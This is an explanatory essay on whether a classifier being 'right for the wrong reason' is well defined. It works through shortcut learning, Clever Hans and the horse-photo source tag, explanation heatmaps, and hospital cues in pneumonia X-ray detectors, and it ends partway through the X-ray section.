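# Whether "the wrong reason" for a classifier's prediction is well defined

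## What "right for the wrong reason" means, and why it may be relative

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cow" or "camel", or film reviews into "positive" or "negative". Critics call a classifier right for the wrong reason when it returns correct labels by responding to something its makers did not want it to use. In a common example, most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a program that checks only the colour of the ground will label most of them correctly. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this as a thought experiment in which the classifier does well on its training photographs but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach.

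Few people would defend grass as a reason for the label "cow", but it is harder to say what is wrong with it. Grass did predict the label in the training photographs, and the classifier was trained only to predict the label. The objection seems to depend on something outside the photographs, and it is not obvious what that is, or whether it is more than what the developers wanted.

### Training, testing and features

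Developers build a classifier by collecting example inputs, attaching the correct label to each, and running a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The examples come from some population, such as the photographs on one website or the patients of one hospital. That population of labelled examples is called the training distribution.

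Developers usually set aside a random part of the examples to test the classifier on inputs it was not trained on. Researchers call this an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed", because a random split ensures that both parts come from the same distribution. The test can detect a classifier that has memorised its training examples, but not one that responds to grass, because grass accompanies cows just as often in the part set aside.

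The inputs a classifier receives in use form its deployment distribution, which may differ from the training distribution. To measure how such a difference affects the classifier's performance, researchers run out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) tests on examples that differ systematically from the training examples.

A feature is any property of an input that a classifier can respond to, such as a shape, a word, or the brightness of one corner. The intended feature is the one the developers wanted the classifier to use, here the look of the animal. The cue is the contested feature, here the grass. A feature is the reason for a prediction when its presence explains why the classifier gave that label. A low temperature is the reason a thermostat switches on the heating in the same sense, which implies no belief or motive.

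### Which feature, and by what standard

The phrase "right for the wrong reason" combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the classifier used a certain feature. Experiments can test this directly by changing the feature, keeping the rest of the input fixed, and checking whether the predicted label changes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls such experiments contrastive evaluations. The second claim is that the feature is a bad one to use. No experiment on the classifier alone can establish this, because it also depends on a standard of wrongness, meaning whatever the critic appeals to in condemning the feature: an ability the classifier should have, the place where people will use it, a causal question, a task, the way humans do the job, or a moral or legal rule.

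*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) repeats a colleague's anecdote that illustrates the difference between the two claims. Rats in a maze appeared to tell apart subtly different wall colours, which was surprising because rats have at best crude colour vision. They turned out to be smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for odour. This showed which feature the rats used, but smell was the wrong feature only because the experimenters were studying sight. If they had wanted to know whether rats can find their way through a painted maze by any means, navigating by smell would have counted as success.

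### The relativity argument

A sceptic can turn this into a general argument about classifiers.

1. The cue predicts the labels in the training distribution.
2. Training rewards a classifier for predicting those labels, and for nothing else.
3. So the training data cannot mark the cue as wrong.
4. So the verdict that the cue is wrong comes from an added specification: a statement, explicit or assumed, of what the classifier should do and which features it may use.

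If the argument works, whether a classifier's reason is wrong depends on the specification. Changing the specification may reverse the judgment, even if the classifier, the data and every prediction stay the same. For example, a program that relies on the ground in a photograph is not using the wrong reason if the goal is to sort photographs by landscape.

Others have made parts of this argument. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, so which one counts as right depends on the developer's intent and expectations. Moneda (2021), in *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality*, reports a remark by Léon Bottou, one of the researchers behind the cow and camel thought experiment, about a classifier that separates huskies from wolves by the snow in the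 picture. Bottou says the model is flawed but statistically correct on that fixed set of images. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious when it ties the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task "in the intended way".

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two situations in which nothing in the training data counts against using a cue. In the first, using the cue makes the classifier more accurate on that data. For example, a skin lesion classifier relied on surgical ink because doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so the most accurate classifier for those images has to use the ink. In deployment there would be no ink, because the classifier would be helping to make the judgment that the ink records. In the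 second situation, several rules do equally well on the data, and the training procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues call such a procedure underspecified. They retrained systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The resulting classifiers scored alike on i.i.d. tests but differed on tests designed to probe which features they used.

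### A cue that beats the intended feature

Suppose the cue predicts the label better than the intended feature does. Half of all examples carry label A and half carry label B. The intended feature points to the correct label in 90% of examples, and the cue does so in 95%. The two features are independent given the label, so among examples with the same label, an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other.

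Consider an example in which the intended feature points to A and the cue points to B. If the true label is A, the intended feature is right and the cue is wrong, which happens with probability 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. If the true label is B, the probability is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. Label B is about twice as likely, so the best guess sides with the cue. The full set of combinations looks like this:

| Intended feature points to | Cue points to | Share of examples | Chance that the label is A | Best guess |
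|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 43% | 99.4% | A |
| A | B | 7% | 32.1% | B |
| B | A | 7% | 67.9% | A |
| B | B | 43% | 0.6% | B |

The best guess matches the cue in every row. The most accurate rule available therefore copies the cue and scores 95%, against 90% for a rule that copies the intended feature. Combining the features gains nothing, because the intended feature never outweighs the cue. (It does affect confidence. A classifier that reports probabilities would be nearly certain when the features agree and only about 68% sure when they disagree.)

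Suppose people use the classifier somewhere else, where the cue agrees with the label at a different rate, r. The rule that copies the cue then has accuracy r. If the intended feature keeps its 90% accuracy, the cue is the better guide only when r is above 0.90. The cue rule's accuracy falls by 25 points to 70% at r = 0.70, and to 10% at r = 0.10.

The training examples don't determine r, because r describes a different population. Ten times as many training examples would make the 95% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow the possible values of r. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats the general point as a matter of definition, because the training objective measures error inside the training distribution and so leaves performance on other distributions underspecified.

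The training examples don't guarantee that the intended feature will keep its 90% rate either. A cheap camera that blurs the animals but leaves the colour of the ground intact could push that rate well below the cue's. Treating r as unknown and the 90% as constant assumes that the intended feature's relationship to the label is the stable one. The ranking depends on both features' rates in deployment, which the training data do not supply.

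Once somebody has supplied the accuracy rates, however, the ranking is not subjective. If the cue is right 70% of the time and the intended feature is right 90% of the time, a person who prefers the cue for its accuracy is mistaken, whatever they intended.

### Can the data condemn a cue after all?

Arjovsky and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly this structure, and its result gives some reason to doubt the claim that training data cannot identify a cue as wrong. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and labelled each image by whether the digit was low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test images.

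An ordinarily trained network scored 87.4% on the training batches and 17.1% on the test. A rule that used only colour would have scored about 85% and 10%, so the network was relying heavily on colour. A comparison network given only grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. The team's method, which looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every batch, scored 70.8% and 66.9%. It mostly avoided using colour, even though the team hadn't specified colour as the cue.

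The method could do this because it used information that ordinary training discards: which batch each image came from. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one batch and 90% in the other, while the digit agreed 75% of the time in both. So the claim that data cannot distinguish the cue from the intended feature is too strong when the data arrive in separate batches.

A defender of the relativity argument can still reasonably reply that, although colour is unstable in the data, whether this is a fault depends on the data seen in deployment. Even in the worse training batch, colour agreed with the label 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the digit. If colour's agreement with the label stayed within the range of the two batches during deployment, colour would always be the better feature. It does worse on the test because the experimenters chose one in which its correlation with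 the label reversed.

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) makes a different proposal. It argues that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should predict the label, because meaning lies in how words combine. If two labels are equally common, each word should appear with each label half the time, and a word that doesn't counts as spurious. Anyone can check this by counting, without knowing what the developer wanted.

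The counting doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, but the decision to apply it does, so the same counts can lead to opposite verdicts. Gardner and colleagues discuss the word "amazing", which is correlated with positive film reviews. They write that exploiting this correlation is useful if the goal is to classify reviews accurately, but that the word is a red herring if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

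Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the check flags far too much. Suppose reviewers happen to like pizza, so that in "the pizza was amazing" both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. Changing "pizza" to "movie" preserves the sentiment and changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not, yet counting treats the two words alike. In Eisenstein's small model of such sentences, every word passes the check only if several probabilities balance exactly, which will almost never happen in real text. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain.

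That conclusion supports the relativity argument less than it may seem to. Knowledge of how English works is added to the data, but it is not a preference, and a developer can be wrong about it. Even if the data do not settle the question, something other than preferences might. The philosopher Sterkenburg makes a related point about the argument that learning algorithms must embody values because data underdetermine what to infer from them. Sterkenburg considers some versions of this argument too hasty, since reasons concerned purely with finding the truth also guide the design of algorithms, but adds that putting those reasons into practice inevitably brings in value judgments as well.

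### Shortcuts and the eye of the beholder

The most cited attempt to define a shortcut, by Geirhos and colleagues, contains both the relativist's point and an answer to it. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had been classifying by location.

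Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four classes, each inside the one before:

1. All possible decision rules. Most are useless, such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel.
2. Rules that solve the training data. Some of these overfit, giving correct answers on the training pictures and failing on fresh pictures from the same distribution.
3. Rules that also solve an i.i.d. test. For the stars and moons there are at least three: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller.
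4. The intended solution, which continues to work on o.o.d. tests.

A shortcut is a rule in the third class that does not make it into the fourth.

Anyone who has the pictures can draw the inner boundaries, up to the third class, by counting errors. That doesn't settle the boundary around the fourth, because there are endlessly many o.o.d. tests and they do not all favour the same rule. Pixel counting fails if the shapes vary in size, and the location rule fails if they vary in position. But if one scrambled each star and moon into an unrecognisable smudge and left it where it was, the shape rule would fail and the location rule would pass. Nobody would accept that as a fair test, because everyone already takes shape to be the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues themselves require a good o.o.d. test to have a well-defined intended solution, so the tests can show whether a network has found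 that solution but not which solution is the intended one.

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". They add that humans often have clear expectations, and that people typically classify such pictures by shape.

The reply has some force, because a widely shared human practice is a firmer standard than one developer's preference. Outsiders can investigate the practice, and a developer can misjudge it. But it is still a fact about people rather than about the pictures, and Geirhos and colleagues say that a network could not possibly infer the difference between the intended rule and the shortcut from the training data. Human practice is also not always the standard that developers want. In medicine, as Geirhos and colleagues note, the aim may be to do better than people.

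Their example also shows how someone can introduce a specification without writing it down. The network that relied on location was fully connected, meaning that every pixel had its own separate connections. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, which according to Geirhos and colleagues would have prevented this shortcut. An engineer who chooses a convolutional network in effect decides that location should not matter, and that decision comes from the engineer's assumptions about pictures, not from the training set.

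### The standards researchers appeal to

If critics add a specification, the usual vocabulary does little to identify it. In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious when it reflects chance or a common cause, rather than one variable causing the other. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, compare this with the looser usage in machine learning, where the term covers links between labels and "non-essential" features that tend to change with the data. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, complain that researchers apply the term to any correlation they find undesirable, whether the feature is irrelevant to the label or is one that even an ideal reader would need. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (May 2026) observed that the field still had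 no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

Bell and Wang surveyed the literature to see what researchers do instead. They searched the Semantic Scholar database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers that had at least one citation and a freely available text. From a random 200 they discarded irrelevant and low-quality papers, which left 49, and added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. Both read and coded these 65 papers and agreed on a set of categories. They then screened the other 513 papers with a research assistant and coded 222 more, for a total of 287.

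The categories, which Bell and Wang call pragmatic frames, are kinds of justification for calling a correlation bad:

| Frame | Correlations a model should use | Papers | Share of 287 | What the critic has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Those that hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% | The distributions that matter |
| Relevance | Those relevant to the task | 104 | 36% | A statement of the task |
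| Harmfulness | Those that do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% | A definition of harm |
| Human-likeness | Those a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% | An account of how people do it |

Only 12 papers, or 4%, used a causal definition, the one closest to what "spurious" means in statistics. The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper could fall under several frames. Bell and Wang also found that papers that appeal to generalizability rarely say which distributions a correlation has to hold in. The requirement is empty unless they do, because no correlation holds in every possible distribution, and requiring one to hold everywhere would make all correlations spurious.

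Bell and Wang's percentages describe published text, and they did not observe researchers at work. An introduction may mention robustness or fairness by convention, even if neither had much to do with why the team rejected a feature. The search terms would also miss papers that discuss the same problem under another name, and Bell and Wang do not claim that their four frames are exhaustive. The survey is good evidence that researchers appeal to several standards, but it cannot show which, if any, is correct.

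Most of these standards agree about the cow and the grass, but they conflict in other cases. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistician's sense, yet Bell and Wang note that it is stable and useful for prediction. They also describe programs that detect abusive messages online. Minority groups receive a disproportionate share of abuse, so mentions of them predict abuse reliably, and this cue generalises. But a program that uses it harms people by penalising them for innocently mentioning who they are.

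Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, imagines a different conflict, in which a network succeeds using features that generalise well but that no human can recognise or has a concept for. Such a network would meet the criterion of generalisability but not that of human-likeness. A critic who calls its reasons wrong needs to explain why doing the task the human way should matter more than doing it successfully.

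### Three answers

One response is that the notion is ill defined, and that calling a reason wrong only expresses someone's dislike of the feature a classifier uses. Bell and Wang come close to this view when they, too, write that spuriousness seems to lie in the eye of the beholder. The view gains support from any case in which informed people agree about the data, the causes and the use of a classifier, but still disagree about whether its reason was wrong and have no further grounds for settling the question.

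Another response is that the notion is well defined once its missing terms are stated. "To the left of the tree" is incomplete until somebody specifies a viewpoint, and then it is a matter of fact. Similarly, "the cue is wrong" might be short for "the cue is wrong for a deployment in which it agrees with the label 70% of the time", which is true or false regardless of anyone's preferences. Formal definitions increasingly take this form. For example, *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) specifies both a training distribution and a deployment distribution. On this view, a cue can be wrong only relative to such terms, and it is unclear who should choose them. A developer who may choose any deployment can make almost any cue count as right.

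The most ambitious response is that part of the notion doesn't depend on anyone's intention. Where people use a classifier and how a correlation got into its data are both facts about the world, and the actual use can differ from what the designer had in mind. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, like grass around cows, from correlations that exist only because of how somebody gathered the examples, like a photographer's signature that appears on every picture of one kind of animal. Such a signature misrepresents the world whatever the designer wanted, so it looks like a defect that anyone could identify. But for a developer who wanted only to sort that one set of pictures, the signature would work well. Defenders of this response have to explain why such a developer is not a counterexample.

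## Clever Hans and the horse photographs with a source tag

Researchers often call a classifier that relies on an unwanted cue a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that performed in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to count, add, read and name musical notes, and Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. A commission that examined the act in September 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then took over the investigation and published his report, *Clever Hans*, in German in 1907.

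### How Pfungst found the cue

Pfungst did most of the questioning himself, after befriending the horse until it answered him as readily as it answered von Osten. His main test compared Hans's answers when the questioner knew the correct answer with his answers when nobody present knew it. To test reading, Pfungst held up cards with numerals so that only Hans could see them. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that tiredness or a strange setting couldn't explain a difference between them.

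| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the numeral on a card | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a named word among placards | 100% of 14 trials | 0% of 12 trials |
| Adding two numbers | 94% of 31 trials | 10% of 31 trials |

Hans was evidently getting help from the questioner. To find out whether he got it by sight, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans strained to look round them, so Pfungst sorted the 102 trials by whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he had, 6% of the 35 in which he hadn't, and 18% of the 11 in which it was unclear. With smaller blinders, it was unclear in 39 of 108 trials, and Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made it look as if Hans could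 answer without seeing him.

The cue was a head movement. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up very slightly without noticing, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the twentieth tap, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. About two dozen other trials went the same way. Hiding the questioner had shown that Hans needed the cue, and these trials showed that he followed it even when it led to the wrong answer.

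### What was wrong with the cue

Hans received bread, carrot or sugar for correct answers, and by that measure he did well. In Pfungst's reconstruction of the lessons, von Osten used wooden pins, then balls, then spoken words, and only von Osten's movement at the final tap stayed the same. Hans got a treat when he stopped tapping at that movement. Like classifier training, the lessons rewarded correct answers, and the movement reliably indicated them.

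The claim that Hans could do arithmetic failed. A horse that can add will get sums right whether or not anyone nearby knows the total. Hans's reason for answering was wrong when judged against the ability people credited him with. Pfungst's test made that standard definite, because he accepted in advance that von Osten's claims would be justified if Hans answered correctly when nobody knew the answer.

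This standard can give a different verdict from one based on deployment. When von Osten asked the questions, he normally knew the answer and stood in plain view, and Hans was right about nine times in ten. If Hans would only ever perform under those conditions, his future use gave no reason to object to his relying on the cue. The claim that he could add would still have been false, because being able to add includes working out sums that nobody has told you.

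The claim that Hans could add was false regardless of what von Osten intended. He sincerely meant to teach arithmetic and believed that he had, but he was mistaken, as a stranger repeating the claim would have been. His intentions do matter to whether the lessons were "training", a question Pfungst discusses. Pfungst decides that they weren't, because a trainer chooses the signals deliberately, though he adds that this makes no difference to the horse.

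As with the rats that smelled the paint, whether Hans answered for the wrong reason depends on which ability is claimed for him. A showman who advertised him as a reader of tiny movements would have been telling the truth, since Hans responded accurately, from as far as three and a half metres away, to movements that onlookers missed. But someone other than the designer can make the claim about ability.

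### The source tag

The best-known "Clever Hans" classifier learned from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare programs for recognising 20 kinds of object. Bach, Montavon and colleagues first described its behaviour in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), and Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined it in more detail in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019).

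The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small-scale patterns of light and dark in several areas of a picture and adds up the evidence. The researchers compared it with a deep neural network already trained on a much larger collection. The two did about equally well on horses, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. Average precision measures how consistently a program ranks pictures with horses above pictures without them.

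To see which parts of a picture each program relied on, the researchers made heatmaps using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the program's score for "horse" and works backwards through the calculation, dividing the score among the inputs to each step in proportion to their contributions. If a step adds 6 from one input to 4 from another, those inputs receive 6 and 4. Each pixel ends up with a share, and the shares add up to the original score.

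For one photograph of a horse and rider, the network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the other classifier's was brightest in the bottom left corner, where a small copyright tag gave the picture's source. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, no one had noticed the tags for almost a decade.

They also used a program to group the heatmaps by similarity, and the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses fell into four groups. In one group the classifier responded to horses and riders, in another to hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding, and in the other two to the tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. The tag was therefore only one of the cues it used to find horses. The same analysis found an unwanted cue in the neural network, which recognised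 aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make each picture square. This padding was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes.

When the researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's answer barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits show that the tag could decide the label, but not how often it did. The meadow may also have contributed, so the same tag might have had no effect on a car in a city street.

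The classifier's reliance on the tag had not hurt its benchmark score, because the test photographs included tagged horses too.

Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that, within this collection, it is "completely valid" to connect horses with the tag. They object that the classifier would probably miss horses in real use, and that it does not truly understand the concept of a horse. The edited pictures support the first objection only indirectly, since they are not a sample of the photographs that users would supply. The second is closer to the objection to Hans. People take a high score for "horse" as evidence that a program can recognise horses, and a program that stops recognising a horse when the tag is erased has less of that ability than its score suggests. A developer who wants only to sort this collection, and says so, makes no mistake, because they do not claim that the program has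 that ability.

However, the ability to recognise horses is harder to define than the ability to add. A questioner's head movement is clearly not part of addition. But hurdles also appear with horses outside this collection, and a person looking at a blurred photograph might use them as evidence too. It is unclear how much a program can rely on the surroundings and still count as recognising the horse.

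Some later authors use the horse's name for a different problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applies "Clever Hans effect" to cases where performance can drop sharply because a cue changes or disappears in a new environment. By that definition, a horse that couldn't add would never show the effect if its questioners always knew the answer.

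### Whether a prediction has a single reason

To say that a classifier gave a label for the wrong reason is to assume that its reason can be identified. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, provide exact definitions for Boolean classifiers, which take a list of yes-or-no features and return a yes-or-no decision:

- A sufficient reason is a set of features of the input that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. It must also be minimal, so that no smaller part of the set gives the same guarantee.
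- The complete reason consists of all the sufficient reasons joined by "or".
- A feature is necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason.
- The word "because" applies only if there is exactly one sufficient reason.

Their example is a rule for college admission. Applicants must pass an exam and have at least one of the following: a previous application, good grades or work experience. Susan passed the exam and has good grades, but has no previous application or work experience. She was admitted because of her exam result and her grades. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience. His exam result is necessary, but it forms a sufficient reason with either his earlier application or his work experience. Since he has two sufficient reasons, Darwiche and Hirth give no "because" statement for him.

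The same definitions apply to a simplified horse classifier that answers "horse" if a picture contains a tag or a horse shape:

| Picture | Label | Sufficient reasons | Label given because of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | Horse | The tag; the horse shape | No single reason |
| Horse without tag | Horse | The horse shape | The horse shape |
| Car with tag | Horse | The tag | The tag |
| Car without tag | Not horse | The absence of both features together | The absence of both |

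In the photograph of the tagged horse, the tag and the horse's shape are each enough to produce the label. Saying that the classifier was right for the wrong reason is misleading, because the shape is an acceptable reason and was also sufficient. Erasing only the tag or painting out only the horse would leave the label unchanged, so someone who removed one feature at a time could wrongly conclude that the classifier used neither.

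This problem affects the explanation of a single prediction, but the classifier's general behavior is definite. The tagged car shows that a tag is enough for the classifier to predict "horse". A critic can establish this without deciding which feature was "the" reason for its prediction on the tagged horse.

The benchmark might not contain a picture that reveals whether the classifier relies on the tag, though. If only horse photographs carry tags, the rule "tag or horse shape" gives the same answer as "horse shape" for every photograph. The rules give different answers only for a tagged picture with no horse, such as the one the researchers made with the sports car.

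The real classifier did not follow this simple rule, since it failed on the edited horse photograph once the tag was gone. A rule that adds up evidence could behave this way. Suppose a picture needs 10 points for the label "horse", and a tag supplies 7, a faint horse shape 5 and a meadow 4. A tagged horse in a meadow gets 16 points. Without the tag it gets 9 and fails, while a tagged car in the meadow gets 11 and passes. The tagged horse has two sufficient reasons, the tag with the shape and the tag with the meadow, so there is no single reason for its label even though the tag is necessary.

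### Evidence from heatmaps and from edited pictures

Heatmaps and edits measure different things. In the example with points, a heatmap would give the meadow a quarter of the score, yet removing the meadow would leave 12 points and the same label. A heatmap also depends on the formula for dividing the score, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used different formulas for their two classifiers, which may account for part of the contrast between the heatmaps. Editing the image avoids this problem because the classifier's answers can be compared directly, although a clumsy edit may introduce a new feature.

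In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps on a cue they had planted. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In one version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures carried a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to predict the label. In another, half of the pictures of each animal carried it, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. The researchers then made heatmaps for test pictures with and without the watermark, using five methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings from the 2019 horse study.

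The watermark stood out in the heatmaps for all three kinds of network, even those trained without it. Its presence in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the relative importance of that area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. An ordinary edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar images.

The networks' performance did distinguish them. The table gives the percentage chance that a network scores a randomly chosen dog picture as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat picture, so guessing would give 50:

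| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Uninformative | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks that had learned from an informative watermark scored 13 points lower when it stopped being informative, while those trained with an uninformative one scored about the same on every test. Given these results, a bright patch over the tag in a horse photograph is weak evidence that the classifier relied on the tag. The main evidence that the Fisher vector classifier did so comes from the edited pictures.

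Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use this kind of edit to measure a classifier's reliance on a cue. They take pictures that lack the cue and that the classifier does not assign to the class associated with it, add the cue to each, and record the share that switch to that class. If the share exceeds 0.85, they treat the classifier as reliant on the cue. Applied to the horse classifier, this test would show how often adding a tag changes the predicted label to "horse". It also avoids the difficulty with the tagged horse, because none of the starting pictures has a sufficient reason for the label before the tag is added.

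Somebody has to suspect a cue before they can add it to a picture, and explanations may not help much with that. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on planted cues. Participants who were not warned about the cues did not reliably reject the defective classifiers, whichever of three kinds of explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only the people shown a measure of how strongly the classifier responded to particular named concepts rejected them. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare the methods.

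Other researchers look for cues inside the network. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) studies a network that labels almost any picture with a certain watermark as a rook, the chess piece, which the researchers showed by adding the watermark to clean test pictures. They then searched the network's internal activity for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts and found one that picked out the watermark. The area it marked overlapped with the watermark's true area by 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match.

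A test set can also expose reliance on a cue without any heatmap. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) describes an experiment in which every training image of a handwritten 6 has a watermark. One test set keeps this pattern, and the other has the watermark on a random fifth of the images, whatever the digit. A classifier that treats the watermark as a sign of a 6 can score well on the first set but will make errors on the second. The horse benchmark had no equivalent of the randomised set, and nobody could have built one for the source tag without first noticing the tag.

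## Pneumonia X-rays and the hospital they came from

The source tag had no connection with horses outside one collection of photographs. The hospital that took an X-ray is a more defensible cue, because some hospitals treat far more pneumonia than others, and a doctor who knows the local rate is right to take it into account. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed that a neural network can recognise the hospital from the image alone. Their results can be used to test the common standard that a reason is wrong if relying on it fails in deployment.

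### Three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one set of networks to detect pneumonia and a separate network to identify the hospital system each X-ray came from.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia | Test X-rays whose hospital the network named correctly |
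|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% | 99.98% |
| NIH | 112,120 | 1.2% | 99.95% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 1.0% | 95.59% |

The pneumonia rates differ partly because the patients differ. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too sick to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differ. At Mount Sinai, a program labeled X-rays from the radiologists' reports and counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The difference in actual pneumonia rates is therefore probably smaller than the labels suggest.

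Heatmaps of the network that identified the hospital were often brightest over a small metal token, which technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. The heatmaps show that the image contains information about which hospital it came from. They don't show that the pneumonia detector, a separate network, responded to the token, although Bell and Wang describe the token as something the detector had learned to use.

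Covering the token would not have removed the cue. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions. On average, about 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suggest that the network may have picked up subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

### Why the hospital is good evidence

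A prior probability is how likely something is before one looks at the evidence in a particular case. Here it is the hospital's pneumonia rate. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence by converting the prior into odds and multiplying them by how many times as common the evidence is among people with the disease as among people without it.

Suppose a certain cloudy patch is five times as common in X-rays with pneumonia as in those without. At Mount Sinai, the prior odds of pneumonia are 0.342 to 0.658, or 0.52. Multiplying by five gives odds of 2.6, or a probability of 72%. At the NIH, the prior odds are about 0.012, so the same patch gives a probability of 6%. A network that used the pooled rate of about 10% for both hospitals would give both patients a probability of 36%, which is much too low at Mount Sinai and much too high at the NIH.

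The hospital an X-ray came from predicts pneumonia fairly well, even without any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which compares pairs of images with different labels, as in the cat and dog experiment, but on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images in the two larger collections, but only 20% of the others. A detector that gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one therefore ranks 73% of such pairs correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and each tie counts as half, which brings the total to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this detector on their test images, and it scored 0.861.

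### Three uses for one network

The networks that did look at the images had these AUCs:

| Trained on | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

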